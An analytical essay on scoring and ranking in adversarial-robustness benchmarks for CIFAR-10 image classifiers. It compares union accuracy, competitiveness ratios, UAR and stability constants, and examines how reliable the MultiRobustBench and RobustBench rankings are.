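Union accuracy, the share of pictures a model classifies correctly under every attack, can't exceed the lowest of the separate accuracies, but it can be well below it. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, PAT and manifold regularisation had nearly the same lowest accuracy over four attacks, 28.7% and 28.4%, but their union accuracies were 27.8% and 21.2%. PAT classifies only 0.9% of the pictures correctly under its worst attack, L∞ noise, but misclassifies them under another. Manifold regularisation does this for 7.2% of the pictures, with warping as its worst attack. The lowest accuracy measures performance against an attacker who must use one attack for all pictures, while union accuracy lets the attacker choose a new attack for each picture.

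Calculating union accuracy therefore requires a record of which pictures the model misclassified, not just the 181 accuracies. MultiRobustBench's binary search already produces this record, so the organisers could publish union accuracies without running more attacks.

Dai and colleagues argue that one very hard attack can dominate the union. If even the best model does no better than chance against some attack, every defence's union accuracy on CIFAR-10 will be around 10% or lower, however well it handles the other attacks. The raw average and the raw union are both still common. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), which trains CIFAR-10 models on a sequence of four attacks, reports both scores, first for the attacks the defender knows so far and then for all four.

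### Scores that divide by a reference

The competitiveness ratio (CR) compares the defence with a specialist for each attack. MultiRobustBench uses two versions, one for each board:

average CR = 100 × mean of [acc(P) / acc\*(P)]

worst-case CR = 100 × smallest value of [acc(P) / acc\*(P)].

CIFAR-10-UA's older score works in two stages. Kang and colleagues first calculate a score for each attack type, called unforeseen attack robustness (UAR), from its six strengths, and then average over types:

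UAR = 100 × (sum of acc over the strengths) / (sum of acc\* over the strengths)

mUAR = mean of UAR over attack types.

Kang and colleagues explain in a summary published by OpenAI that a UAR near 100 means the defence does about as well as one built with prior knowledge of the attack.

Dai and colleagues define two more variants, which combine the accuracies before dividing:

CR-exp = 100 × [mean of acc(P)] / [mean of acc\*(P)]

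CR-max = 100 × [smallest acc(P)] / [smallest acc\*(P)].

The "max" in CR-max refers to the largest error, which corresponds to the smallest accuracy. The two minimums in its formula can come from different attacks. For a single attack type with all strengths weighted equally, CR-exp equals UAR.

### Two defences, eight scores

Suppose a benchmark has two attacks, P and Q, with reference accuracies of 70% and 20%. Defence A scores 56% against P and 4% against Q. Defence B scores 42% against P and 10% against Q.

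| Score | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 30 | 26 | A |
| Union accuracy | 0 to 4 | 0 to 10 | depends on the pictures |
| UAR, if P and Q are two strengths of one type | 66.7 | 57.8 | A |
| mUAR, if P and Q are different types | 50 | 55 | B |
| Average CR | 50 | 55 | B |
| Worst-case CR | 20 | 50 | B |
| CR-exp | 66.7 | 57.8 | A |
| CR-max | 20 | 50 | B |

A's ratios are 56/70 = 80% on P and 4/20 = 20% on Q, and B's are 60% and 50%. A's 14-point lead in accuracy on P becomes a 20-point lead in ratio, while B's 6-point lead in accuracy on Q becomes a 30-point lead in ratio, so B has the higher average CR.

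CR-exp is also an average of the same ratios, but it weights each one by its reference accuracy, whereas average CR weights them equally. P gets a weight of 70/90 and Q gets 20/90, so A's CR-exp score is 80 × 7/9 + 20 × 2/9 = 66.7.

The UAR and mUAR rows show that Kang and colleagues' score treats attack strengths and attack types differently. With the same four accuracies, A ranks higher if P and Q are weak and strong versions of one attack, and B ranks higher if they are different attacks.

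Which defence is better depends on the purpose. Someone who expects to face P and Q equally often will see fewer errors with A. A researcher who wants to know how close a defence comes to the best achievable accuracy has some reason to prefer B. However, B's 10% against Q is no better than guessing on CIFAR-10. The reference accuracy for Q is only 20%, so average CR would also credit a program that always answered "frog" with a ratio of 50% on Q.

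### How many points a point is worth

Dividing by reference accuracies gives the conditions different weights. The accuracies Kang and colleagues list for L2 noise on CIFAR-10 show how much the weights can vary. The table shows how much one extra percentage point of accuracy at one strength changes UAR and an average CR over the same six strengths.

| L2 strength (0-to-255 scale) | Reference accuracy | Gain in UAR | Gain in average CR |
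|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90.1% | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 80 | 86.4% | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 160 | 79.6% | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 320 | 67.3% | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 640 | 49.9% | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 2,560 | 17.3% | 0.26 | 0.96 |

Average CR weights accuracy at the highest attack strength more than five times as heavily as accuracy at the lowest. It therefore gives the most weight to the strengths at which the pictures are most likely to no longer show their original class. UAR weights all six strengths equally.

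Dai and colleagues say that the difficulty of each attack type can still bias mUAR, because mUAR weights the types equally, and that CR corrects for this. This objection seems weak, because mUAR already divides each type's total by that type's own reference total, and average CR also weights types equally when each has 20 strengths. The two scores differ instead in how they treat strengths within a type.

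On CIFAR-10-UA, dividing by the reference also gives the attack types similar weights. The six reference accuracies add up to 372 for Elastic, 422 for L1 noise and 444 for JPEG, so a point of accuracy against Elastic counts only 19% more than one against JPEG. Since Kang and colleagues had already matched the strengths by difficulty, mUAR should rank defences much as a plain average would.

Both boards on MultiRobustBench give very little direct weight to clean accuracy. If ordinary training reaches 95% on untouched images, raising a defence's clean accuracy from 72% to 89% adds only about 0.1 to its average CR. The indirect effect is larger, because an error on an untouched image counts at every attack strength.

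### Whether the division changed the real rankings

Dai and colleagues also ranked the sixteen models by CR-exp and CR-max. CR-exp keeps the top three of the average board in the same order. CR-max keeps the same three models at the top of the worst-case board but reverses their order.

CR-exp divides every defence's average accuracy by the same number, so it always gives the same ranking as average accuracy. The plain average, which needs no reference models, would therefore have produced the same top three. Dividing by the reference may change the order further down, but Dai and colleagues don't report whether it does.

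The reversal on the other board has a similar explanation. CR-max divides every defence's lowest accuracy by the same number, so it ranks defences by their lowest accuracy. Worst-case CR is a defence's lowest ratio, which may come from a different attack than its lowest accuracy. For example, a defence C might score 7% against P and 12% against Q.

| Defence | Accuracy on P and Q | Ratio on P and Q | Worst-case CR | CR-max |
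|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56%, 4% | 80%, 20% | 20 | 20 |
| C | 7%, 12% | 10%, 60% | 10 | 35 |

C has the better lowest accuracy, 7% against A's 4%. But C fails on P, where a specialist gets 70%, so worst-case CR ranks it below A. An attacker who can pick one of the two attacks will succeed more often against A. A user who cares only about that attacker is better served by the lowest accuracy, and ranking by it would reverse the order of the top three on MultiRobustBench.

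Dai and colleagues also found that both alternatives give higher scores than the official versions. CR-max can never be lower than its official counterpart. For the attack where the defence's accuracy is lowest, dividing that accuracy by the smallest reference accuracy gives at least as much as dividing it by the attack's own reference accuracy, which in turn gives at least the defence's smallest ratio. CR-exp, however, exceeds average CR only if a defence tends to have higher ratios where the reference accuracy is higher. The models on the board must therefore come closer to the specialists on easy attacks than on hard ones, as defence A does.

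They chose the official versions because a ratio for each attack is easier to interpret than a ratio of two totals. That is a fair reason, but this choice makes the scores more sensitive to errors in individual reference accuracies.

### The reference models

In theory, acc\*(P) is the best accuracy that any model of the permitted kind can reach against P. Nobody knows this number, so Dai and colleagues estimate it. They train three ResNet-18 networks on each attack and average their accuracies. If each strength counts as a separate attack, as it does in the score, this takes 540 networks, plus three with ordinary training for the untouched images. They train each network for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and keep the version with the highest robust accuracy on the test images.

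Choosing the version on the test images makes the reference accuracies slightly too high, because the best epoch's advantage is partly luck. This lowers every defence's score. If it raised the reference for Q from 20% to 21%, B's ratio on Q would fall from 50% to 47.6%. Setting aside some training images for the choice would avoid the problem.

A poorly trained reference has the opposite effect. If the networks trained on Q had reached only 10%, B's ratio on Q would have been 100% and its average CR would have risen from 55 to 80. A's average would have risen by only 10 points. The same error enters every defence's score, but it adds most to the scores of defences that do well on the affected attack.

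A higher reference accuracy could also change the winner. On average CR, A and B tie when Q's reference accuracy is 30%. If somebody found a better way to train against Q and raised the reference from 20% to 32%, A would lead B by 46.3 to 45.6, even though neither defence had changed.

Parts of the real reference may be too low. MultiRobustBench's reference models are trained on the attack being scored, whereas Kang and colleagues also tried models trained at other strengths, because this sometimes gives higher accuracy, and took the best result. For the perceptual attack, Dai and colleagues train the reference networks with a fast approximation to one of the two searches used in testing. The strongest attacks are probably the hardest to train against, and low references for those attacks affect the score most. The site charts each defence's accuracy against that of the directly trained models,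 so readers can look for odd values.

#### Scores above 100

ResNet-18 is a small network, and nine of the sixteen ranked models use a larger one. A larger network can beat the reference. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16, trained with 50 million synthetic images, at 70.69% accuracy under L∞ noise. If a ResNet-18 reached 50% against the same attack, the WideResNet's ratio would be 141%.

Dai and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the score can reflect improvements from better architectures. But it also means that a defence can make up for a failure on one attack with a ratio above 100% on another. Ratios of 141% and 0% average 70.5%, slightly more than ratios of 70% and 70%. Readers who want to compare training methods also have to separate the effect of the method from that of the network's size.

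A single model may be unable to reach 100, because the reference is a different set of networks for each attack. A score of 67 therefore does not mean that a better model could gain the other 33 points. The same limit appears even with one attack type. On the ImageNet subset that Kang and colleagues used, the best UAR against L∞ noise for a model trained on L∞ noise was 89.1, because the reference at each strength came from whichever model did best at that strength.

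The formulas for CR-exp and CR-max also use separate specialists in the denominator, although the general definition of CR would compare a defence with the best single model for the whole set of attacks. Separate specialists make the denominator at least as large, so they can only lower these two scores. They don't affect the rankings, because the denominator is the same for every defence.

### Adding an attack to an average or a minimum

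Dai and colleagues plan to add new attacks to the benchmark, which will affect the two boards differently. Adding an attack or a strength can never raise a defence's worst-case CR, because that score is the smallest of the defence's ratios. Union accuracy can't rise either, because a picture then counts only if the defence also classifies it correctly under the new attack.

Adding a condition can raise or lower a defence's average. If the average over n conditions is a, and the defence's ratio on the new condition is r, the new average is (n × a + r) / (n + 1), which is higher than a when r is higher than a. For example, suppose a defence has an average CR of 67.76 over 181 conditions, and a new attack type is added at 20 strengths. The defence's score rises to 70.0 if its ratios on the new conditions average 90%, and falls to 63.0 if they average 20%.

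Unlike a minimum, CR-max can rise when an attack is added, because the new attack can lower its denominator. Defence A has a CR-max of 20 (100 × 4/20). If a third attack has a reference accuracy of 10% and A scores 5% against it, A's lowest accuracy is still 4%, but the lowest reference accuracy falls to 10%, so A's CR-max doubles to 40. It would be odd for a worst-case score to improve because the benchmark had become harder, which is another argument for the version Dai and colleagues chose.

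Adding attacks to the list can lower a model's worst-case score but never raise it, so a fall in worst-case scores after an update doesn't mean that defences have got worse. A designer who persuaded the organisers to add easy attacks could raise a model's average score, but not its worst-case score. Ranks can still move in either direction on both boards, because a new attack may hurt the leader more than its rivals.

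A minimum also depends only on the worst of the 181 conditions, so improvements on the other 180 don't change the score. In a presentation of the benchmark, Dai and colleagues say that attacks that move pixels around generally dominate the worst-case scores. A designer who makes a model much better against noise may therefore see no change in its score.

Scoring by the minimum can rank a model that has learned nothing above trained defences. The program that always answers "frog" has 10% accuracy under every condition, so its smallest ratio is about 10/95, or 10.5%, on the untouched images. That is about three times the best worst-case score on the board, 3.30. MultiRobustBench's entry conditions would exclude this program because its gradients are zero, but a barely trained network might pass. In experiments with L∞ training, Dai and colleagues found that worst-case CR fell quickly during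 the first 50 epochs and then stayed roughly level, while average CR generally rose with longer training. They explain that an untrained network is essentially guessing, so it gets about 10% even against the worst attack, and that training makes it more vulnerable to such attacks.

### The stability constant

The boards also list a stability constant (SC) for each model, which doesn't affect the ranks. Dai and colleagues describe SC as a measure of how much accuracy fluctuates when the attack gets slightly harder. A user would want to know, for example, if a model trained on L2 noise up to 0.50 does well at 0.50 but collapses at 0.51.

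To compare the difficulty of different attacks, they use the error of the reference model, s(P) = 1 − acc\*(P). They then pair each condition that the defence saw in training, P₁, with every other condition, P₂, whose difficulty is within 3 percentage points:

SC = largest value of |acc(P₁) − acc(P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|.

The conditions seen in training are the same ones that the site's "% Attacks Seen" column counts. Lower values are better.

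Suppose a model trained on L∞ noise has 60% accuracy at a strength where the reference error is 30%, and 45% accuracy under an Elastic setting where the reference error is 32%. The accuracies differ by 15 points and the reference errors by 2, so the ratio for this pair is 7.5. If the reference error for Elastic had been 30.02% instead, the ratio would have been 750.

The published values fall into groups according to what the models trained on.

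| Training | Models | Conditions seen | Stability constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| L2 noise | 4 | 5 | 457.71 to 1,110.00 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ noise | 5 | 16 | 1,494.00 to 2,502.00 |
| L∞ noise | 4 | 7 | 1,801.00 to 2,309.50 |
| LPIPS attack | 2 | 21 | 4,947.00 to 5,823.00 |

Training against more attacks tends to make SC worse even if the model's accuracies don't change, because SC is a maximum over pairs of conditions, and adding pairs can raise a maximum but not lower it. PAT, which has the highest SC, has 21 seen conditions to pair with others. Manifold regularisation used no attacks in training, so its only seen condition is the untouched images, and few attacks have a reference error within 3 points of theirs. Its SC of 1.75 therefore does not show that it is thousands of times more stable than PAT. For this reason, the MultiRobustBench site advises readers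 to use SC only to compare defences trained on the same attacks.

The size of these numbers is another problem. Two accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points, so for a value of 5,823, the reference errors in the two conditions must differ by less than 0.018 points. Three reference models tested on 10,000 images make 30,000 predictions, and 0.018 points is about five of them. The four values for L2-trained models all fit a difference of seven predictions in 30,000, or a small multiple of seven. On the simplest reading, the best of these models lost 10.68 points of accuracy between the two conditions and the worst lost 25.90.

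SC therefore depends heavily on near-ties between reference models, which are largely a matter of chance. Retraining the reference models from different random starting points could widen a gap of seven predictions to 70, which would cut the value for that pair to a tenth. This would also explain why Dai and colleagues found that changing the 3-point limit generally made no difference. The pair that sets the maximum is usually so close in difficulty that any sensible limit includes it.

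Comparisons within a group are more meaningful because the models share the same pairs and reference errors. Variation regularisation, which Dai and colleagues designed to reduce the drop on unforeseen attacks, has a lower SC than the matching baseline in all three groups where they tested it, by 22% for L∞ training, 18% for L2 and 15% for LPIPS. If the same pair of conditions sets the value for both models in a group, the drop in accuracy is smaller by the same percentage.

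A more reliable measure would ignore pairs whose difficulty differs by less than, say, one point, or average the drops instead of taking the largest slope. For now, readers can learn more about how a defence copes with unfamiliar attacks from the site's charts of accuracy against attack strength, which show where accuracy drops and by how much.

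## Reading the ranks: what the boards have shown and how far a rank can be trusted

No model is in the top three of both MultiRobustBench's average board and its worst-case board. The table combines the two lists as Dai and colleagues published them in 2023. The competitiveness ratio (CR) compares a defence's accuracy with that of models trained for each attack.

| Defence | Network | Clean accuracy | Average CR | Worst-case CR |
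|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNG with extra real pictures | WideResNet-28-10 | 88.87% | 67.76 (1st) | at most 2.47 |
| TRADES on L2 noise, with a million synthetic pictures | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.79% | 65.44 (2nd) | at most 2.47 |
| MNG | WideResNet-28-10 | 81.45% | 63.54 (3rd) | at most 2.47 |
| PAT with variation regularisation | ResNet-50 | 72.47% | 4th or 5th | 3.30 (1st) |
| PAT | ResNet-50 | 71.58% | 6th | 3.04 (2nd) |
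| Manifold regularisation | ResNet-18 | 72.14% | 4th or 5th | 2.47 (3rd) |

Variation regularisation penalises a network when two altered versions of the same picture lead to different outputs.

The three worst-case leaders rank fourth to sixth on the average board and have the lowest clean accuracies of all sixteen models. Dai and colleagues think there may be a trade-off between clean accuracy and worst-case robustness. The evidence is thin, because two of the three models use PAT, so the pattern comes from only two methods. The score itself also contributes to the pattern, since it favours networks that have learned very little.

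### Why 3.30 is worse than guessing

A worst-case score of 3.30 means that, under at least one of the 181 conditions, the model's accuracy was 3.30% of the reference accuracy. The reference accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the model classified at most 330 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly under that condition, while random guessing would get about 1,000 right. The other fifteen models have lower scores, so each of them also does worse than guessing under at least one condition.

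An attacker pushes the classifier away from the right answer, so a classifier that the attacker can steer will do worse than chance. An undefended classifier does so even under weak noise. The worst-case board shows that every defence is almost as vulnerable to at least one attack.

PAT scores 3.04 on the board, but its lowest accuracy in the four tests by Laidlaw and colleagues was 28.7%. Those tests used attack strengths that correspond roughly to steps 6 to 12 of MultiRobustBench's 20. PAT's low score must therefore come from stronger attacks or from a type that Laidlaw and colleagues did not test, such as Elastic.

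Elastic is the obvious candidate, because warping is generally the hardest kind of attack to withstand. Its range doesn't look unreasonably strong, since it ends at about 1, where Kang and colleagues list a reference accuracy of 58.2%. They used targeted attacks, which are easier to withstand, so MultiRobustBench's reference accuracy is probably lower. Even so, a specialist defence can apparently learn to resist Elastic at strengths where the general defences may be failing.

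Removing Elastic would probably not bring the models above chance, though. PAT's accuracy falls 43 points, from 71.6% on clean pictures to 28.7% at 8 levels of L∞ noise, and MultiRobustBench tests up to 25.5 levels. PAT seems unlikely to stay above 10% there, since it could lose no more than another 19 points while the noise tripled. But the claim that every defence is worse than guessing may well depend on the upper half of the strength grid.

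Readers can test part of this on the site by deselecting Elastic and looking at the new worst-case scores. Any score below 10 still means an accuracy below 10%, whatever the reference accuracy.

### Network size, training time and extra pictures

The models on the boards differ in several ways at once, so Dai and colleagues also ran experiments that changed one thing at a time. They trained networks against four kinds of attack: the perceptual attack used in PAT, L∞ noise, L2 noise, and a random choice of L1, L2 or L∞ noise for each picture. They generally trained three networks for each setting.

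- **Size:** They compared ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, where the number is the count of layers.
- **Training time:** They trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and tested a copy saved every 5 epochs.
- **Data:** They trained a ResNet-18 with and without a million synthetic pictures from a diffusion model, mixing 350 synthetic pictures with 150 original ones in each batch.

| Attack used in training | Best sizes | Longer training: average score | Longer training: worst-case score | Synthetic pictures: average score | Synthetic pictures: worst-case score |
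|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | ResNet-18 and 34 | rises | falls | rises | about the same |
| L∞ noise | ResNet-18 and 34 | rises | falls, then levels off | rises | about the same |
| L2 noise | ResNet-18 and 34 | rises | falls, then levels off | rises | falls |
| L1, L2 or L∞ at random | ResNet-34 on average, ResNet-18 at worst | rises | falls quickly, then slowly | rises | rises |

With L∞ training, ResNet-101 had much higher clean accuracy than the small networks but a lower CR. This is surprising because larger networks usually do better against the attacks they were trained on. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the attack types used in training.

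Size may not be the whole explanation. The dividing line falls between ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, which have similar numbers of parameters, roughly 22 and 26 million in their standard ImageNet versions. But ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 pass the data through a narrow layer inside each block, and the two smaller networks do not. Widening one kind of network step by step would separate the two explanations. The board's leaders also don't fit a simple preference for small networks, since the top three by average score are all WideResNets.

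In the experiment with PAT, the worst-case score fell over time because of Elastic alone. For the other attack types, the score at the worst strength generally rose with training, though for the perceptual attack it began to fall after about 100 epochs. Dai and colleagues then added Elastic attacks of strength 0.7 to the training, using whichever attack, perceptual or Elastic, raised the network's error more. The curves hardly changed, possibly because the perceptual attack usually raised the error more and the network therefore saw few warped pictures.

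The training-time curves show what happens during one long run, so they are a poor guide to whether a designer should plan a short run or a long one. This is because of the learning rate, which sets how much the network changes at each step. Dai and colleagues cut it to a tenth after half of the epochs and again after three-quarters. In a 200-epoch run, the first cut comes at epoch 100, so a copy saved at epoch 95 has trained only at the initial rate. A network trained for 95 epochs in total would have finished at the lowest rate.

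Extra synthetic pictures raised the average score in all four cases, the most consistent result of the three experiments. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from variety rather than additional training. If an epoch means one pass through the 50,000 original pictures, a network with synthetic data processes more than three times as many pictures per epoch. Since longer training also raises the average score, a fair comparison would give both networks the same number of training steps.

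Adding the same million pictures improved worst-case robustness once, reduced it once and made little difference twice. Collecting more data is a sensible way to move up the average board, but there is no good reason to expect it to improve worst-case robustness.

### What separates first place from third

The first- and third-place models on the average board used the same method, MNG, on the same kind of network. The first-place model also used robust self-training, in which an existing classifier labels extra pictures for the new model to train on. The extra data adds 4.22 points of CR and 7.42 points of clean accuracy, while the gap between first and second place is only 2.32 points.

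The ranking does not show that MNG is the best training method. Without extra data, MNG scores 1.90 points less than a model trained on L2 noise alone with a million synthetic images. A fair comparison would use the same data for both methods.

The board contains one fairly clean comparison. Besides MNG without extra data, three other entries are WideResNet-28-10 models trained on L1, L2 and L∞ noise of the same strengths: AVG and MAX training from Tramèr and Boneh, and a method by Maini and colleagues that picks the most damaging noise type at every step of the attack. These three rank eighth or lower on the average board, which is reasonable evidence for MNG's way of training. However, all three came from MNG's code repository, so its designers may have put less effort into tuning their rivals' methods than their own.

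### How much of a gap is chance

Each accuracy comes from a sample of 10,000 pictures, and another 10,000 would give a slightly different result. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and the sample has *n* pictures, the standard error is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For an accuracy of 50%, this is 0.5 points. About 95% of samples would fall within two standard errors, or 1 point either way.

Dividing by a reference accuracy enlarges the margin. The table treats the reference as exact, which makes the margins slightly too small.

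| Reference accuracy | Defence's accuracy | Margin on accuracy | Ratio | Margin on ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | ±1.0 | 66.7 | ±1.1 |
| 50% | 25% | ±0.8 | 50 | ±1.7 |
| 20% | 10% | ±0.6 | 50 | ±2.9 |

Averaging over 181 conditions doesn't remove this error, because every condition uses the same 10,000 pictures. If the sample happens to contain many pictures of frogs that are easy to classify, accuracy will be a little too high against all the attacks.

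We can still put a limit on the error. Average CR equals the average of the pictures' individual scores, and a picture scores higher the more attacks it survives. If the reference accuracies had a harmonic mean of 50%, a picture that survived every attack would score 200 points. With an average score of 67.76, the standard error could then be at most 0.95 points, and the margin at most 1.9. Reaching that limit would require every picture to survive either all the attacks or none of them, so the real margin is probably closer to 1 point.

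The 4.22-point gap between first and third place is therefore very unlikely to be chance. The 2.32-point gap between first and second is probably real too, especially since two models tend to fail on the same difficult pictures, which makes the gap between their scores more stable than either score.

The order at the top of the worst-case board is much less certain. If the three leaders all do worst under the same condition, and its reference accuracy is 60%, their scores correspond to about 198, 182 and 148 correct pictures. The first two differ by 16 pictures, but sampling error alone could shift that difference by almost 40 if their errors are unrelated. The 50-picture gap between first and third is somewhat more convincing.

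The organisers could measure these margins from the binary-search results they already have. They could draw 10,000 pictures at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recompute every model's score, then repeat this a thousand times. The more often two models swapped places across the draws, the less their order could be trusted.

Chance affects training as well as the sampling of pictures, since a second training run with a different random starting point would produce a different model. Dai and colleagues trained three networks per setting in their experiments and plotted the spread, but a method's place on the board depends on a single run. A small gap between two entries is therefore some evidence about those two models, but much weaker evidence about the methods that produced them.

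Two models trained with the same method can score very differently, as with Jin and Rinard's manifold regularisation. The version that Laidlaw and colleagues tested had 72.1% clean accuracy and 36.8% under L∞ noise. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 from what appears to be an earlier version of Jin and Rinard's paper, with 90.84% clean accuracy and 1.35% under the same strength of noise.

### What to check besides the rank

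Several columns on MultiRobustBench help to explain a model's place.

- **Extra data.** The site's column covers only real pictures. The model in second place therefore has a cross there, despite its million synthetic pictures, and readers have to look for those in the description under the model's name.
- **Architecture.** The cleanest comparisons are between models with the same network. A WideResNet-28-10 that beats a ResNet-18 may owe its lead to its size.
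- **Compute.** The site now has a column in petaFLOPs (units of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations), presumably for the cost of training.
- **Attacks seen.** The names of the training attacks are more useful than the percentage.
- **Results by attack type.** One chart compares a model's score on attacks it trained on with its score on all others. Another gives its score for each of the nine types, which matters most to anyone who has a particular attacker in mind.

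A model's rank can depend on how long it was trained as well as on its method. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained a large network on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 epochs and reached 72.17% accuracy under L∞ noise. The same network design reached 74.97% after 10,000 epochs. Longer training alone added those 2.8 points, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring ranks on RobustBench. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) studied how robustness grows with network size and data, and found that the best earlier methods had used more computation than their level of robustness required. Because ranks don't account for computation, a designer with less computing power might do better with a lower-ranked method.

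### The boards in 2026

MultiRobustBench's compute column does not appear in the screenshots from 2023, so someone has worked on the site since the paper came out. But the top threes above are the 2023 results, and several of the strongest single-norm models appeared after the paper, so anyone quoting these rankings should give the date and check the live table before calling a model the current leader.

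RobustBench has grown more visibly. Its L∞ board for CIFAR-10 had 63 models in 2021 and 99 rows by April 2026, including one undefended network for comparison. The leader, a WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits*, was trained with 300 million synthetic images. Its accuracy under L∞ perturbations of 8/255 is 73.71%, about 7 points higher than the best result from March 2021.

The board ranks each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it, and this changes the order near the top. A model called MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the leader's network, would be first with its 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowered that to 73.10%, so it is second. A network with a built-in differential equation fell from 71.28% to 64.20% in the same way and ranks sixteenth instead of fourth. On the board for CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures in 100 classes,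 RobustBench also lists a result from an attack published in 2024. Such corrections are a good sign that the boards are being maintained.

New entries seem to have slowed, though. The most recent papers on the CIFAR-10 board date from 2024. Wu and colleagues reported 74.97%, which would put their model first by more than a point, but the model was not on the board in April 2026. Better models may therefore exist than the one ranked first on RobustBench.

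Many models in neighbouring ranks also differ in accuracy by less than the sampling error. The models ranked eleventh to fourteenth are within 0.77 points of one another, but each accuracy has a margin of error of about ±0.9 points.

### Whether a single-norm rank predicts robustness to other attacks

RobustBench tests far more models than MultiRobustBench, so it would help if a high rank on RobustBench implied resistance to unseen attacks. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used 706 models to test whether it does. They took 187 from RobustBench or other published work and trained the rest themselves.

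For each CIFAR-10 model trained on L∞ noise of 8/255, they measured accuracy against that noise and against six attacks not used in training: L∞ noise of 12/255, L2 noise of 0.5, StAdv, ReColor, and the perceptual attacks PPGD and LPA. They then fitted a straight line relating accuracy against the training noise to accuracy against each of the other attacks. R² measures the quality of the fit, from 0, when the first accuracy does not help predict the second, to 1, when all the points lie on the line.

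R² was above 0.7 for the other kinds of noise, and the relation was also strong for ReColor, but R² was low for PPGD and close to 0 for LPA and StAdv. A good rank for L∞ noise is therefore useful evidence about L2 noise and recolouring, but almost no evidence about warping.

A few models from Li and colleagues' table show how this affects the ranks. The last column is the average over the six unseen attacks.

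| Model | Rank on L∞ noise | L∞ noise, 8/255 | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better diffusion models, WideResNet-70-16 | 1 | 70.7% | 35.8% |
| Adaptive smoothing, two combined networks | 2 | 69.5% | 46.7% |
| Better diffusion models, WideResNet-28-10 | 4 | 67.3% | 35.2% |
| Hypersphere embedding, WideResNet-34-20 | 70 | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 76 | 52.6% | 26.5% |

The model with hypersphere embedding, which rescales the network's internal features and weights to a fixed length, is 17 points behind the leader on L∞ noise but 10 points ahead of it on unseen attacks. It rises from 70th place to third in OODRobustBench's overall ranking, which weights unseen attacks and changed pictures equally. Another model drops from 22nd to 57th, mainly because it fails on noisy photographs, not because of the unseen attacks.

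In the table, the larger of the two networks trained with better diffusion models scores 3.4 points higher on L∞ noise but only 0.6 points higher on unseen attacks. Li and colleagues found more widely that larger networks improved somewhat on unseen attacks, but by much less than their gains on the seen attack would predict. Dai and colleagues found a stronger effect in ResNets, where larger networks did worse outright.

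Li and colleagues also extended their line to a hypothetical model with 100% accuracy on L∞ noise, and predicted that it would average only 52% on the six unseen attacks. This prediction is not a reliable ceiling, because the line fits some of the attacks badly and the model with hypersphere embedding is already about 16 points above it.

That gain is large enough to warrant checking. RobustBench gives the same model 53.74% under AutoAttack, close to Li and colleagues' 53.8%, so its reported accuracy on L∞ noise seems reliable. But the warping, recolouring and perceptual attacks all rely on gradients, with no black-box check like AutoAttack's. Rescaling a network's features could make these attacks less effective without making the model more robust.

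The two kinds of rank disagree about two neighbouring models on MultiRobustBench's average board. PAT is sixth, but it scored 28.7% in the tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, which would rank it in the nineties on RobustBench. The seventh-placed model was trained on L∞ noise with synthetic images, and what seems to be the same WideResNet-28-10 is 29th on RobustBench, with an accuracy of 60.73%.

Li and colleagues also tested several defences meant for more than one attack, and the order of these defences partly confirms the worst-case board. PAT with variation regularisation did best, averaging 47.8% on the six attacks, followed by PAT with 43.3%, MAX training with 30.0% and ordinary L∞ training with 27.9%. The choice of attacks favoured PAT somewhat, because two of the six, PPGD and LPA, are closely related to the attack it trains on.

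Another defence did less well than its designers' tests suggested. Ibrahim et al. (2023), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, used a training method that encourages similar robustness against every training attack. On their own set of CIFAR-10 attacks, it reached 23.5% accuracy, compared with 16.9% for the best existing method. On the six attacks used by Li and colleagues, a model trained this way averaged 26.1%, slightly below ordinary L∞ training. The two comparisons used different baselines as well as different attacks, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that a lead on one set of attacks doesn't guarantee a lead on another.

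### Whether CIFAR-10 results carry over to other pictures

Even against a familiar attack, models lose accuracy on new pictures of the same kind, but their ranking mostly holds. Li and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 models on four other collections with the same classes, and on CIFAR-10 pictures with blur, fog, noise and other corruptions. Models trained on L∞ noise lost 18 points of accuracy on average. The order of the models stayed much more stable, with R² above 0.9 for most of these changes.

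The exceptions include the model that fell to 57th place. It lost 46 points when Li and colleagues added random noise to the pictures before attacking them, while the average model lost 9.

Larger images are harder to assess because MultiRobustBench has no ranking for them, but some general findings do seem to hold. Li and colleagues ran the same kind of analysis on ImageNet models trained on L∞ noise. Unseen attacks lowered the models' scores by 22 points on average, and accuracy against noise was again a poor predictor of accuracy against warping and perceptual attacks.

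Findings about particular networks are less safe to transfer. Wu and colleagues point out that WideResNets have dominated RobustBench's CIFAR-10 board, while transformers, which split a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate, lead on ImageNet. Their transformer overtook the WideResNets on CIFAR-10 once they added 50 million synthetic pictures, so the difference may depend more on the amount of data than on image size. Either way, someone who used the CIFAR-10 board to choose a network for ImageNet would probably have picked the wrong kind.

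The benefit of synthetic data may be just as hard to carry over to ImageNet. A million synthetic pictures is 20 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures, so the same ratio would require about 26 million synthetic ones, each with 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture. Matching the ratio used by the top entry on RobustBench would require more than 7 billion.

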